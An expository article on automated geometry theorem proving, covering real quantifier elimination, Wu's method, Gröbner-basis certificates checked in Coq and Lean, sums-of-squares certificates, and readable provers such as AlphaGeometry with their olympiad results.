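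For someone certifying a theorem, "true on parts" is best read as a warning that the formal description allows unintended figures. It also has some use in research. Kovács and colleagues report that studying such cases led one member of the group to a converse of Varignon's theorem, which says that the midpoints of the sides of any quadrilateral form a parallelogram.

### Tarski's procedure for the real numbers

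To handle order properly, a prover has to work with real numbers and allow inequalities. Tarski's decision procedure does both. The theory he describes in *What Is Elementary Geometry?* has variables only for points. Its two basic relations are that y lies between x and z, and that x is as far from y as z is from u. You can combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for every point" and "there is a point". For instance, you can express that three points are on a line by saying that one of them lies between the other two. Tarski showed that his axioms settle every sentence in this language, and that an algorithm can determine which sentences are true. In coordinates, the sentences become statements about polynomial equations and inequalities between real numbers.

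The algorithm works by *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a condition of the form "there is an x such that …" with an equivalent condition that doesn't mention x. For example, "there is a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Eliminating all the variables from a statement, one at a time, leaves only comparisons between numbers, which a computer can check.

The usual technique today is *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*, which George Collins introduced in 1975. As Kovács and Vajda (2021), in *Extending GeoGebra/realgeom with QEPCAD B to obtain proofs on geometric inequalities*, explain, it cuts space into connected regions on which every polynomial in the problem keeps the same sign. Take the polynomial x² + y² − 1, which is zero on a circle of radius 1. You first cut the plane vertically at x = −1 and x = 1, where the circle begins and ends, and then cut each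 piece wherever the circle passes through it:

| Piece of the plane | Cells | Number |
|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | the whole piece | 1 |
| x = −1 | below, on and above the circle | 3 |
| −1 < x < 1 | below the circle, lower arc, inside, upper arc, above | 5 |
| x = 1 | below, on and above the circle | 3 |
| x > 1 | the whole piece | 1 |

That makes 13 cells. To prove that every point inside the circle is to the left of the line x = 1, you only have to test one point per cell, because the polynomial x − 1 also keeps its sign on each cell. The inside of the circle is the only cell where x² + y² − 1 is negative, and it contains (0, 0). Since 0 < 1, the claim is true at that point and therefore throughout the cell.

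The procedure can be too slow to use when a problem has many variables. It removes them one at a time, and each removal creates new polynomials that mark where the old ones cross or turn back. The number of polynomials can roughly square at every step, so in the worst case the work is doubly exponential in the number of variables, n, growing about as fast as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, this expression is already more than four billion. Kovács and Vajda conclude that there is no hope of covering all problems in a feasible time, although they expect large speedups for the specific kinds of problem that come up in geometry.

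Their own program, GeoGebra Discovery, is an experimental version of GeoGebra that tries equations first and turns to quantifier elimination if they aren't enough. For example, you can draw a triangle and ask how a² + b² compares with c². There is no fixed ratio between the two, so the program sets up an inequality problem. With two corners at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the third at (x, y), c is 1 and

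a² + b² = (x − 1)² + y² + x² + y²

The program then eliminates x and y to find which values this sum can take when y isn't zero. In less than a second, it returns exactly the numbers above ½. So a² + b² > c²/2 in every triangle, and no constant larger than ½ would work.

The results depend a lot on which algebra software the geometry program uses. In March 2021, QEPCAD B, a free program for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, solved 41 of 113 test problems within 30 seconds, while the commercial system Mathematica solved 107. Allowing 20 minutes hardly helped. The developers then added another free program, Tarski, which simplifies a problem and splits it up before passing it to QEPCAD B. With Tarski, Brown and colleagues solved 117 of 131 comparison problems, as many as Mathematica, and 35 of 46 problems that asked for a direct proof of an inequality, compared with Mathematica's 33. These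 were mostly simple or moderately difficult problems about triangles. Brown and colleagues describe the choice as between "imperfect but feasible" complex geometry and "perfect but infeasible" real geometry.

A small example shows what real geometry adds. Suppose C is a point on the line through A and B, and we want to know when AC + CB = AB. If A is at 0, B is at 1 and C is at t, the two lengths on the left are ±t and ±(1 − t). Only one of the four sign combinations always adds up to 1, so the complex method finds the statement true on parts. In *Towards Detection of Partial Truth via Real Geometry*, Brown, Kovács and colleagues solve the same problem over the real numbers and find that t must be between 0 and 1, which means C is on the segment AB. They also prove Viviani's theorem, that the distances from a point inside an equilateral triangle to the three sides add up to the height. The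 proof took six seconds on a 2018 laptop. The theorem fails for points outside the triangle, so the prover needs inequalities to state the hypothesis, even though the conclusion is an equation.

GeoGebra Discovery outputs "true" even when a statement holds for only a substantial share of figures. For a triangle with sides f, g and h, both f² + g² > h² and f² + g² ≤ h² count as true, because each holds for a whole region of positions of the third corner. The program marks such answers with the letter c, for "component". A reader who overlooks the c could mistake both a statement and its opposite for theorems.

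### What remains outside

Tarski's theory covers figures with a fixed number of points. It can express a theorem about all pentagons, or one about all hexagons, but not one about all polygons, because that would require a variable for a set of points of any size. It also leaves out the circumference and area of a circle. Tarski considered a larger theory with variables for finite sets of points, which can express all of these. But finite sets make it possible to count, so the larger theory includes problems about whole numbers that no algorithm can decide.

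Problems like these do come up in competitions. AlphaGeometry2's input language can express 88% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other 12% involve inequalities, nonlinear relations, three dimensions or arbitrarily many points. Algebra over the real numbers can in principle decide the first three kinds, but not the last, because each test covers only one number of points and there are infinitely many to test.

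### How far the methods get in practice

A computer may run out of memory before a decision procedure reaches its answer. This caused most of the failures in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, a 2024 paper in which Wu's method solved 15 of 30 olympiad problems. The authors entered the problems by hand into JGEX, a geometry program that includes Wu's method. Four problems needed constructions that JGEX doesn't have. Wu's method solved 14 of the other 26 within five seconds and one in three minutes. On the remaining 11, the laptop used up its 16 gigabytes of memory within five minutes. An earlier test by AlphaGeometry's developers had reported only 10 solutions for Wu's method, so the quality of the software evidently matters. The authors complain that the few existing programs are slow and support too few constructions.

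Memory use can grow quickly because a polynomial of degree D in K variables can have as many terms as there are ways to choose D things out of D + K. For degree 4 in 10 variables that is 1,001 terms, and for degree 8 in 20 variables it is more than three million. *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026) concludes that Wu's method is complete for geometry with equations, but that this growth severely limits its use. Gröbner bases are no better in the worst case, when both they and cylindrical algebraic decomposition take doubly exponential work. But ordinary geometry problems are usually far from the worst case, and GeoGebra Discovery still uses the older method for some problems because it is much faster.

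Other provers have since beaten the 2024 result. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, solved 28 of the same 30 problems with a synthetic prover that doesn't use a neural network, and AlphaGeometry2 has solved all 30. Duan and colleagues consider most of the 30 problems relatively easy, so Wu's method solving fifteen of them is weak evidence of how it would do on hard ones.

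In *Automated proving in planar geometry based on the complex number identity method*, Kovács and Peng (2025) represent each point of the plane by a complex number, x + iy. They can then express many geometric facts as the condition that some ratio is real. For instance, O is on the line through A and B if (A − O)/(O − B) is real. To prove Thales' theorem, they write the hypotheses as three such ratios and the conclusion as a fourth, and find that the product of all four is −1, so if the first three are real and not zero, the fourth must be real too. Their program took 7 milliseconds to prove a case of Varignon's theorem, and 141 milliseconds to prove that the angle bisectors of a triangle meet in a point. However, the ratios can't always distinguish between different facts. The ratio for "AC is perpendicular to BC" is also real when the two lines are parallel, so the method proves slightly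 less than Thales' theorem.

A more effective way to save memory is to avoid putting the whole figure into one system of equations. In *MechGeo*, a language model plans the proof and sends only selected steps to a computer algebra program. For one olympiad problem from 2008, a single system would have had 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns. The plan replaced it with six systems, each with three equations in 10 unknowns and one condition that a polynomial isn't zero, and two others that were no larger. Shen and colleagues also tested the method with and without the algebra program. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, it proved 73 of 231 geometry statements with the program and 29 without it. With the program and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it proved 175.

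## How can an independent program check the algebra?

Computer algebra systems are large programs, and a bug in how one multiplies or divides polynomials could make an algebraic prover accept a false statement. One remedy is to prove the program correct. Grégoire, Pottier and Théry (2008), in *Proof Certificates for Algebra and their Application to Automatic Geometry Theorem Proving*, describe a Gröbner basis program that their group had verified in Coq (now Rocq). It ran about ten times slower than ordinary programs, and most changes to the code required a new proof. The three researchers chose instead to have an unverified program search for a certificate and have Coq check it.

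The certificate consists of *cofactors*, the polynomials by which you multiply the hypotheses so that they add up to the conclusion. If the hypotheses are h₁ = 0, …, hₙ = 0 and the conclusion is g = 0, the cofactors c₁, …, cₙ satisfy

g = c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ

Without using any geometry, a checker multiplies out the right-hand side, collects like terms and compares the result with g. If they agree, the theorem is true, because the right-hand side is zero whenever all the hypothesis polynomials are.

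Pythagoras's theorem has a very short certificate. Put the right angle at (0, 0) and the other corners at (p, q) and (r, s). The hypothesis is that h = pr + qs is zero, and the conclusion is that

g = (p² + q²) + (r² + s²) − (p − r)² − (q − s)²

is zero. Multiplying out gives g = 2pr + 2qs = 2h. The only cofactor is the number 2, as Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2024), in *Describing, through Maple, GeoGebra Discovery's new features*, point out.

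### Why true statements have certificates

Sometimes no cofactors produce the conclusion itself, but they do produce a power of it. Pottier (2008), in *Connecting Gröbner bases programs with Coq to do proofs in algebra, geometry*, gives the example of proving x + y = 0 from x² + xy = 0 and y² + xy = 0. Every term in the hypotheses has degree 2, so multiplying them by polynomials can never give a term of degree 1 such as x. However,

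(x + y)² = 1·(x² + xy) + 1·(y² + xy)

Both cofactors are 1. The hypotheses make the right-hand side zero, so (x + y)² = 0 and therefore x + y = 0.

Hilbert's *Nullstellensatz*, German for "theorem of zeros", guarantees that a power is always enough over the complex numbers. If g is zero at every complex solution of the hypotheses, there are cofactors and a positive whole number r such that

gʳ = c₁h₁ + … + cₙhₙ

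Conversely, any equation of this form proves the statement, so a statement of this type is true for complex coordinates exactly when it has a certificate. In geometry, Grégoire and colleagues found that r = 1 nearly always works.

The denied conclusion from the Gröbner basis test, written here as zg = 1 with a new variable z, explains where the power comes from. If the theorem is true, a weaker form of Hilbert's theorem allows you to write 1 as a sum of multiples of the hypotheses and of 1 − zg. All of these are supposed to be zero, so you have derived 1 = 0. For Pottier's example, the sum is

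1 = z²(x² + xy) + z²(y² + xy) + (1 + z(x + y))(1 − z(x + y))

Replacing z with 1/(x + y) makes the last product vanish, and multiplying through by (x + y)² then gives the earlier certificate. This works in general, with r equal to the highest power of z in the cofactors of the hypotheses. A checker can accept either version.

The same trick covers statements that two things are different. To prove that x² ≠ 1 implies x ≠ 1, write the hypothesis as t(x² − 1) = 1 and suppose that x = 1. The certificate is

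1 = (t + tx)(x − 1) − (t(x² − 1) − 1)

Both brackets that ought to be zero appear on the right, so this again gives 1 = 0.

### A certificate for the parallelogram

Wu's method produces cofactors as a by-product of its divisions. In the parallelogram theorem, the corners were A = (0, 0), B = (u₁, 0), C = (u₂, u₃) and D = (x₂, x₁), and the diagonals crossed at O = (x₄, x₃). The hypotheses and the conclusion AO = OC were

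- h₁ = u₁x₁ − u₁u₃
- h₂ = u₃x₂ − (u₂ − u₁)x₁
- h₃ = x₁x₄ − (x₂ − u₁)x₃ − u₁x₁
- h₄ = u₃x₄ − u₂x₃
- g = 2u₂x₄ + 2u₃x₃ − u₂² − u₃²

The divisions multiplied g by u₃ and by I = u₂x₁ − u₃x₂ + u₁u₃, and they ended in zero. If you keep track of everything you subtracted along the way, you get

u₃·I·g = 2u₂·I·h₄ + (u₂² + u₃²)·(2(u₃h₃ − x₁h₄) + u₃h₂ + u₃h₁)

With N again standing for u₂² + u₃², the cofactors are u₃N for h₁, u₃N for h₂, 2u₃N for h₃ and 2u₂I − 2x₁N for h₄. A checker can confirm the identity without any information about the divisions.

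The identity holds for all values of the variables, including those that don't describe a parallelogram. For example, let u₁ = 1, u₂ = 2, u₃ = 1, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Then h₁ = 1, h₂ = −2, h₃ = 1, h₄ = −1, g = 1 and I = 5. The left-hand side is 5, and the right-hand side is −20 + 5·(6 − 2 + 1) = 5.

The factor u₃·I on the left encodes the non-degeneracy conditions. You can also rewrite it using only the free variables. Since I = 2u₁u₃ + h₁ − h₂, moving the extra terms to the right gives a certificate for 2u₁u₃²·g. The cofactors of h₁ and h₂ become u₃(N − g) and u₃(N + g), and the other two stay the same. The condition is now that u₁ and u₃ aren't zero.

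Xiao and colleagues proved the general form of this identity in Lean. For any triangular system, a product of powers of the initials times g equals a sum of multiples of the system's polynomials plus the remainder. So whenever the remainder is zero, a program that keeps the quotients from Wu's method already has a certificate.

### Certificates in Coq

Pottier connected Coq to three programs that compute Gröbner bases. His tactic sends the polynomials to one of them, receives the cofactors, and has Coq confirm the identity with its ordinary rules for algebra. The user can then paste the cofactors into the proof script, so Coq can recheck it later without the outside program.

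Pottier tested the tactic on Pappus's theorem, with the two given lines placed along the coordinate axes. A fast program called F4 failed, and another, GB, took 9 seconds. A third, gbcoq, is generally slow but took 3 seconds. A similar procedure in the proof assistant HOL Light took 77. Gbcoq was fast here because Pottier had changed it to stop as soon as it found cofactors for the conclusion, often long before the Gröbner basis was complete. The change sometimes made it a thousand times faster. But he found the general case of Pappus's theorem, with the lines in any position, too complicated to compute.

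Grégoire and colleagues went further with the same idea and proved 22 theorems, including some of the hardest in Chou's collection. They had first tried plain lists of cofactors, but for Feuerbach's theorem the check took much longer than the search. Their solution was to let the certificate define intermediate polynomials and reuse them. Suppose the hypotheses are P₁ = x² + 1 and P₂ = xy − 1, and the conclusion is P = x³ − y. The certificate has two lines:

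P₃ = yP₁ − xP₂

P = xP₁ − P₃

The first line produces x + y, and the second uses it to produce the conclusion. Without the intermediate step, the certificate would be P = (x − y)P₁ + xP₂. This is no longer than the two-line version, but for large problems, intermediate steps can make the certificate considerably shorter.

| Theorem | Finding (seconds) | Checking (seconds) | Certificate (characters) | Expanded cofactors (characters) |
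|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desargues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 4,551 | 6,359 |
| Feuerbach | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16,999 | 52,569 |
| Ceva | 181 | 2.5 | 477,414 | 538,644 |
| Pascal, for a circle | 397 | 12 | 864,509 | 732,982 |

For the hard theorems, checking a certificate was usually faster than finding it, but not in every case. In an artificial example built from Fibonacci numbers, the certificate shrank from 307,720 characters to 630, but Coq took 68 seconds to check it, while the search had found it in 0.008 seconds.

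The program that finds the certificates has about 3,500 lines of code, and the Coq part has about 500. Coq has also verified that if the checker outputs "true", the conclusion is zero whenever the hypotheses are. Another proof assistant could reuse all the certificates if someone wrote a checker for it, and Ceva's theorem would then take a few seconds instead of three minutes.

The non-degeneracy conditions still required manual work. For Desargues' theorem, about two triangles in perspective, Grégoire and colleagues ran the search with eight coordinates as free variables and got a polynomial factor in front of the conclusion, like u₃·I above. They split it into seven factors, translated each one back into geometry, and added the resulting cases to the statement as exceptions, such as two corresponding sides being parallel. The current version of the tactic, nsatz, does part of this job.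 According to the Rocq manual, if you declare some variables as parameters, the tactic may leave you to prove that a polynomial in them isn't zero.

Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier project by Génevaux, Narboux and Schreck that connected a simple version of Wu's method to Coq. There too, an outside program runs the method and Coq validates a certificate. Wu's method therefore doesn't have to run inside a proof assistant for its results to count as formal proofs.

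Finding and checking can be separated for only some questions about complex numbers. Harrison's *Complex quantifier elimination in HOL* presents two procedures. One handles any mixture of "for every" and "there is". The other uses Gröbner bases and handles only statements that begin with "for every", a simpler form that most geometry theorems have. Only the second can separate finding from checking, and it is also more efficient. Outside geometry, *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) lists linear programming and logical satisfiability among the other problems for which proof assistants use certificates.

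### GeoGebra and Lean

GeoGebra Discovery used to answer only yes or no. *Showing Proofs, Assessing Difficulty with GeoGebra Discovery* (Kovács, Recio and Vélez, 2024) introduced the ShowProof command, which displays the coordinates, the equations, any added non-degeneracy conditions and a certificate. The program can decide whether a theorem is true without the certificate, so finding one takes extra computation. Users can export the result to Maple, Mathematica or Giac and check it there.

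Some of these certificates are simple enough to read. Take the theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet in a point. Let P be the point where the altitudes from A and B cross. Then h₁ = 0 expresses that AP is perpendicular to BC, h₂ = 0 that BP is perpendicular to AC, and g = 0 that CP is perpendicular to AB:

- h₁ = (p₁ − a₁)(c₁ − b₁) + (p₂ − a₂)(c₂ − b₂)
- h₂ = (p₁ − b₁)(c₁ − a₁) + (p₂ − b₂)(c₂ − a₂)
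- g = (p₁ − c₁)(b₁ − a₁) + (p₂ − c₂)(b₂ − a₂)

Multiplying out shows that g = h₂ − h₁, which proves the theorem.

Kovács and colleagues measure a theorem's difficulty by the highest degree among the cofactors. By this measure, the altitude theorem has difficulty 0, since its cofactors are 1 and −1. With the equations GeoGebra Discovery normally uses for the altitudes, the difficulty is 1, and it rises to 2 if the program also fixes the positions of two corners to save variables. Pythagoras's theorem goes from 0 to 1 if you prove it by assuming its conclusion is false. The number therefore depends partly on how someone wrote the problem down, and Kovács and colleagues present the measure as a first attempt.

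In Lean, the polyrith tactic gets cofactors from the computer algebra system SageMath, and Lean verifies them. The grobner tactic uses Lean's own general-purpose automation. Shen and colleagues' MechGeo gets cofactors from an outside program, either Singular or SymPy, and Lean checks these too.

None of this requires a definition of Gröbner bases in Lean. *Formalizing Gröbner Basis Theory in Lean* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds the theory, including a proof that the remainder test for Gröbner bases is correct. This matters for showing that a polynomial is not a sum of multiples of the hypotheses. Cofactors can certify that a polynomial is such a sum, but a failed search for them doesn't prove that none exist. A non-zero remainder does, provided the divisors are a Gröbner basis.

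Buchberger also found a way to check whether a proposed basis is a Gröbner basis. For each pair of polynomials in it, you multiply both so that their leading terms match, subtract one from the other, and divide the result by the proposed basis. If the remainder is zero for every pair, the set is a Gröbner basis. Guo and colleagues proved this criterion in Lean. They don't have a program that computes Gröbner bases in Lean, because its standard polynomials suit general proofs better than fast calculation. They plan to compute the bases elsewhere and use the criterion to verify them.

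### Sums of squares

A theorem that holds for real numbers but not for complex ones can't have a certificate of the kind described so far. One example is the earlier theorem that a triangle with a² + b² + c² = ab + bc + ca is equilateral. The remedy is to allow squares in the certificate:

(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² = 2(a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca)

The hypothesis makes the right-hand side zero, so the sides must be equal. The checker still only multiplies out and compares. It relies on only one new fact, that real squares are never negative.

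Such a certificate can also derive a contradiction. Call the bracket on the right h, and deny a = b by adding t(a − b) = 1. Then

1 + (t(b − c))² + (t(c − a))² = 2t²h − (t(a − b) + 1)(t(a − b) − 1)

The right-hand side should be zero, but the left-hand side is at least 1. A real version of the Nullstellensatz guarantees that a certificate of this form exists whenever a system of equations has no real solutions. Kovács and colleagues would like to extend ShowProof in this direction, but they list as an open question whether anyone has implemented an algorithm that finds the simplest such expression.

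Sums of squares also certify inequalities. Take GeoGebra Discovery's result that a² + b² > c²/2 in every triangle. With corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (x, y), as before,

a² + b² − c²/2 = 2(x − ½)² + 2y²

In a nondegenerate triangle, y isn't zero, so the right-hand side is positive. Anyone can check this line by hand, whereas the original answer depended on two large programs. When the hypotheses also include inequalities, the certificate may multiply them together. For instance, t² ≤ t follows from 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 because t − t² = t(1 − t), and neither factor is negative.

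Not every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares. The standard example, due to Theodore Motzkin, is

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y²

Multiplying the polynomial by x² + y² + 1 gives a sum of squares. Because this multiplier is always positive, the product is still a valid certificate. Such a multiplier always exists, but finding it can be hard. Pottier notes that Coq's tactic for sums of squares proves only some of the true inequalities between real polynomials.

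### From the algebra back to geometry

Cofactors prove a statement about polynomials. To conclude something about points and lines, you also need to know that the polynomials represent the geometry correctly, for example that x₁x₂ + y₁y₂ = 0 expresses a right angle. If you define points as pairs of numbers, this is mostly a matter of definition. But if you start from geometric axioms, as Euclid did, you first have to construct the numbers.

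GeoCoq, a library of formal geometry for Rocq, defines multiplication geometrically from Tarski's axioms. *From Tarski to Descartes* (Boutry, Braun and Narboux, 2016) follows a construction that goes back to Descartes. The points of a line serve as the numbers, and two of them, O and E, stand for 0 and 1. To multiply A by B, you take a point E′ off the line and draw the parallel to EE′ through B, which meets the line OE′ at B′. The parallel to E′A through B′ then meets the original line at the product. If B stands for 3, B′ is three times as far from O as E′ is, so the product is three times as far from O as A.

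Boutry and colleagues then had to prove that these operations obey the usual rules of arithmetic. The proof that A·B = B·A uses Pappus's theorem, and the proof that (A·B)·C = A·(B·C) uses Desargues's theorem. Next they gave every point of the plane two coordinates and proved that two segments are equally long exactly when the sums of their squared coordinate differences are equal. This step needs Pythagoras's theorem, which they had to prove geometrically because an algebraic proof would have relied on the link between geometry and algebra that they were still building. Once they had a few such translations, they could use the algebraic prover to establish others.

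With this link in place, a certificate proves a theorem that follows from Tarski's axioms. Boutry and colleagues used it to prove the nine-point circle theorem. In *GeoCoq*, Boutry and Narboux (2025) show a proof of a few lines that the medians of a triangle meet in a point. The proof converts the statement to algebra and then calls nsatz. The formal conclusion is that either the third median passes through the crossing point of the other two, or the three corners lie on a line, so the theorem includes the degenerate case.

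This guarantee requires a large library of about 150,000 lines and 4,700 lemmas. The user doesn't have to trust those lines, since Rocq's kernel checks them. Boutry and Narboux describe GeoCoq as the only formalization of geometry that reaches coordinates and connects them to algebraic provers. About a tenth of its lemmas have a handwritten Lean version.

### What still has to be trusted

Readers must still trust the checker, among other things. The checker is the code that multiplies and compares polynomials in a stand-alone program, or the kernel in a proof assistant.

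The other is the translation into polynomials, where small choices can matter. The usual polynomial for "C is on the line AB" is zero for every C if A and B coincide. Pottier found that Pappus's theorem is false if the hypotheses use this polynomial, because it allows degenerate figures. He used a stricter definition, that C = aA + (1 − a)B for some number a, which forces C to equal A when A and B coincide. Checking the algebra would not show which definition to use.

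Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because anything follows from them. If someone enters both x = 0 and x = 1 by mistake, then 1 = x − (x − 1), and multiplying by g gives valid cofactors for any conclusion g. Grégoire and colleagues warn that this can happen when people add non-degeneracy conditions, and that detecting it can take an extremely large amount of computation. It's often enough to find one figure that satisfies all the hypotheses and conditions. For the parallelogram, the numerical example used earlier to check the division satisfies all four hypotheses, and neither u₃ nor I is zero there, so the hypotheses and conditions are consistent.

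GeoCoq proves that each formula matches its geometric definition, which removes the risk of a wrong formula. But its proofs start from a formal statement, which may not match the original problem. If the problem puts a point between B and C, and the person entering it only requires the point to be on line BC, GeoCoq can prove a theorem about the wrong figure.

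## Do any geometry provers write proofs a person can read?

Yes, several provers write their proofs in terms of areas, angles and circles, which makes them much easier to follow than a polynomial certificate. The best of these provers solve more olympiad problems than an average gold medallist. Their proofs give a weaker guarantee than a certificate, though, because most of the programs take some facts from a drawing instead of proving them.

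### The area method

According to Duan and colleagues, Shang-Ching Chou and two co-workers used the area method in 1993 to produce readable proofs of more than 400 theorems. The method expresses a theorem's conclusion in terms of areas and ratios of lengths, then removes the constructed points one at a time, starting with the last, until only free points remain.

Ceva's theorem makes a short example. Take a triangle ABC and a point P, and let the lines AP, BP and CP meet the opposite sides at D, E and F. Then

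(AF/FB) · (BD/DC) · (CE/EA) = 1

To remove F, compare the triangles CAP and BCP. They share the side CP, so their areas are in the same ratio as the distances of A and B from the line CP. That line crosses AB at F, so AF and FB are in this ratio too. If we write [CAP] for the area of CAP, we get the first of these equations, and the other two work the same way:

- AF/FB = [CAP]/[BCP]
- BD/DC = [ABP]/[CAP]
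- CE/EA = [BCP]/[ABP]

When you multiply the three right-hand sides, everything cancels and leaves 1. The areas are signed, positive if the corners run anticlockwise and negative if clockwise, so the same three equations also hold when P is outside the triangle. By comparison, the polynomial certificate that Coq checked for the same theorem was nearly half a million characters long.

Each step is still a substitution into a formula, and researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) group it with Wu's method in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, while Duan and colleagues call it synthetic.

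### Full angles

Proofs that use ordinary angles often split into cases, depending on which side of a line a point is on. *Full angles* avoid many of these cases. The full angle ∠(*a*, *b*) between lines *a* and *b* is the anticlockwise turn that makes *a* parallel to *b*. Half a turn leaves a line parallel to itself, so 180° counts as 0°.

With this definition, two lines are parallel when their full angle is 0° and perpendicular when it is 90°. The rule ∠(a, b) + ∠(b, c) = ∠(a, c) holds wherever the lines are. For example, if a is perpendicular to b and b is perpendicular to c, then ∠(a, c) = 90° + 90° = 180° = 0°, so a and c are parallel.

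TongGeometry, the prover by Zhang and colleagues, uses full angles throughout. The geometry problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°. TongGeometry proved that ∠KIL = ∠XPY. The two statements are equivalent for full angles, because swapping an angle's two lines changes its sign and 180° counts as zero.

The disadvantage of full angles is that, like polynomial equations, they can't distinguish the internal bisector of a triangle's angle from the external one. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out that *Newclid*, a rewritten version of AlphaGeometry's rule engine, therefore has identical facts for the centre of the inscribed circle and the centre of an escribed circle. The two centres differ only in their coordinates in the engine's drawing.

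### The deductive database

A *deductive database* is a collection of facts that a program extends by applying a fixed list of rules, until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. Newclid's full list has about 70 rules. Two of them are enough for the midpoint theorem, in which AB = AC, M is the midpoint of BC, and the goal is that AM is perpendicular to BC:

- If X is the midpoint of YZ, then XY = XZ.
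- If PY = PZ and QY = QZ, then PQ is perpendicular to YZ.

The program tries to fit the points of the figure to the letters in each rule. The first rule fits with X = M, Y = B and Z = C, and the second then fits with P = A and Q = M. For every new fact, the program records the rule and the earlier facts that produced it. Once it reaches the goal, it traces these records back and discards everything the goal didn't need. The result is a proof:

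1. MB = MC, because M is the midpoint of BC.
2. AM is perpendicular to BC, because AB = AC and MB = MC.

If someone replaced the reason in line 1 with AB = AC, no rule would fit, so the line would fail an inference check.

Most of the computing time goes into finding which points fit each rule. In the original AlphaGeometry engine, the number of steps needed to search for similar triangles could grow as the eighth power of the number of points. AlphaGeometry2 computes a description of each triangle's shape and looks for repeats. This and other changes cut the average time for one run on 25 hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

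AlphaGeometry also added algebra to the rules. The engine gives each line a direction, d, and turns facts about angles into linear equations. "AB is parallel to CD" becomes d(AB) = d(CD), and the directions of perpendicular lines differ by 90°. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios of lengths linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine derives new facts from these equations by ordinary elimination, then looks for the smallest set of equations that gives each new fact. A reader can follow such a step because it only adds and subtracts known angles or the logarithms of known ratios.

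### AlphaGeometry

The rules relate points that are already in the figure, but many proofs need an extra point. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, the engine first deduces everything it can. If the results don't include the goal, a language model adds a point, such as the midpoint of a segment, and the engine starts again with the larger figure.

The developers trained the model on 100 million theorems that they generated automatically. They drew random figures, ran the engine to find facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. Some of those points don't appear in the theorem's statement, and these gave the model its examples of useful constructions.

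AlphaGeometry's language model only suggests points to add to the figure, and the engine makes every deduction in the final proof. A useless suggestion wastes time but can't make a false theorem true, because adding a point doesn't change any facts about the existing points. The proof is correct if the engine's rules are true, the program applies them correctly, and the conditions it reads off its drawing hold. AlphaGeometry has no small kernel that rechecks the result.

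The engine also solves more problems without the language model than the name "AI" may suggest. On a set of 30 olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry solved 14 with the engine alone and 25 with the language model. But Sicca and colleagues point out that on a larger set of 231 problems, the engine solved 92% with extra points from hand-written rules and 99% with points from the language model. Duan and colleagues matched AlphaGeometry's result on the 30 problems by adding points at random.

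Their own prover, HAGeo, chooses points a little more selectively. It measures its drawing to find points that happen to lie on an additional line or circle. For instance, if H is the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet, the midpoint of AH lies on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so it is a candidate to add. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems with this strategy and no neural network.

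### Scores since 2024

The 50-problem set below covers all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, some of them split in two. The 30-problem set contains those up to 2022 that AlphaGeometry's original language could express.

| Prover | First published | Solved of 30 | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, engine only | 2024 | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 2024 | 25 | 27 |
| TongGeometry | 2024 | 30 | – |
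| AlphaGeometry2 | 2025 | 30 | 42 |
| HAGeo | 2025 | 28 | – |
| InternGeometry | 2025 | – | 44 |
| Average gold medallist | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

AlphaGeometry2's language covers 88% of the IMO problems from those years, up from 66% for the first version. Chervonyi and colleagues added linear equations between angles or distances, and statements about what happens when a point moves. The language still can't express, for example, inequalities or an arbitrary number of points. AlphaGeometry2 also failed on two problems that its language can express. Both need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its rules don't include.

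It can also handle two names for the same point. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and you want to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to start with a point X′ where a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Two different lines meet only once, so X′ must be X. The first AlphaGeometry couldn't use this method because it required all points to be different.

TongGeometry appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Its deductive database solved 18 of the 30 problems without a language model. The complete system took at most 38 minutes per problem on a machine with one graphics card.

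InternGeometry, a language-model agent, has the highest score on the larger set. Zhao, Shen and colleagues trained it on 13,000 examples, 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry2 (*Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

These sets no longer separate the best provers well. Human raters gave 21 of the 30 problems a difficulty below 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings. With roughly the same number of attempts, HAGeo solved 263 of them and AlphaGeometry solved 177. Of the 22 problems rated 6 or higher, HAGeo solved one and AlphaGeometry none. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there.

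### How readable are the proofs?

Some geometry provers write proofs that experts, at least, can mark. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2024 IMO geometry problem within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, gave the solution the full seven points. A 2024 gold medallist judged TongGeometry's two solutions to the same problem correct, and both used the same extra point as the official solution.

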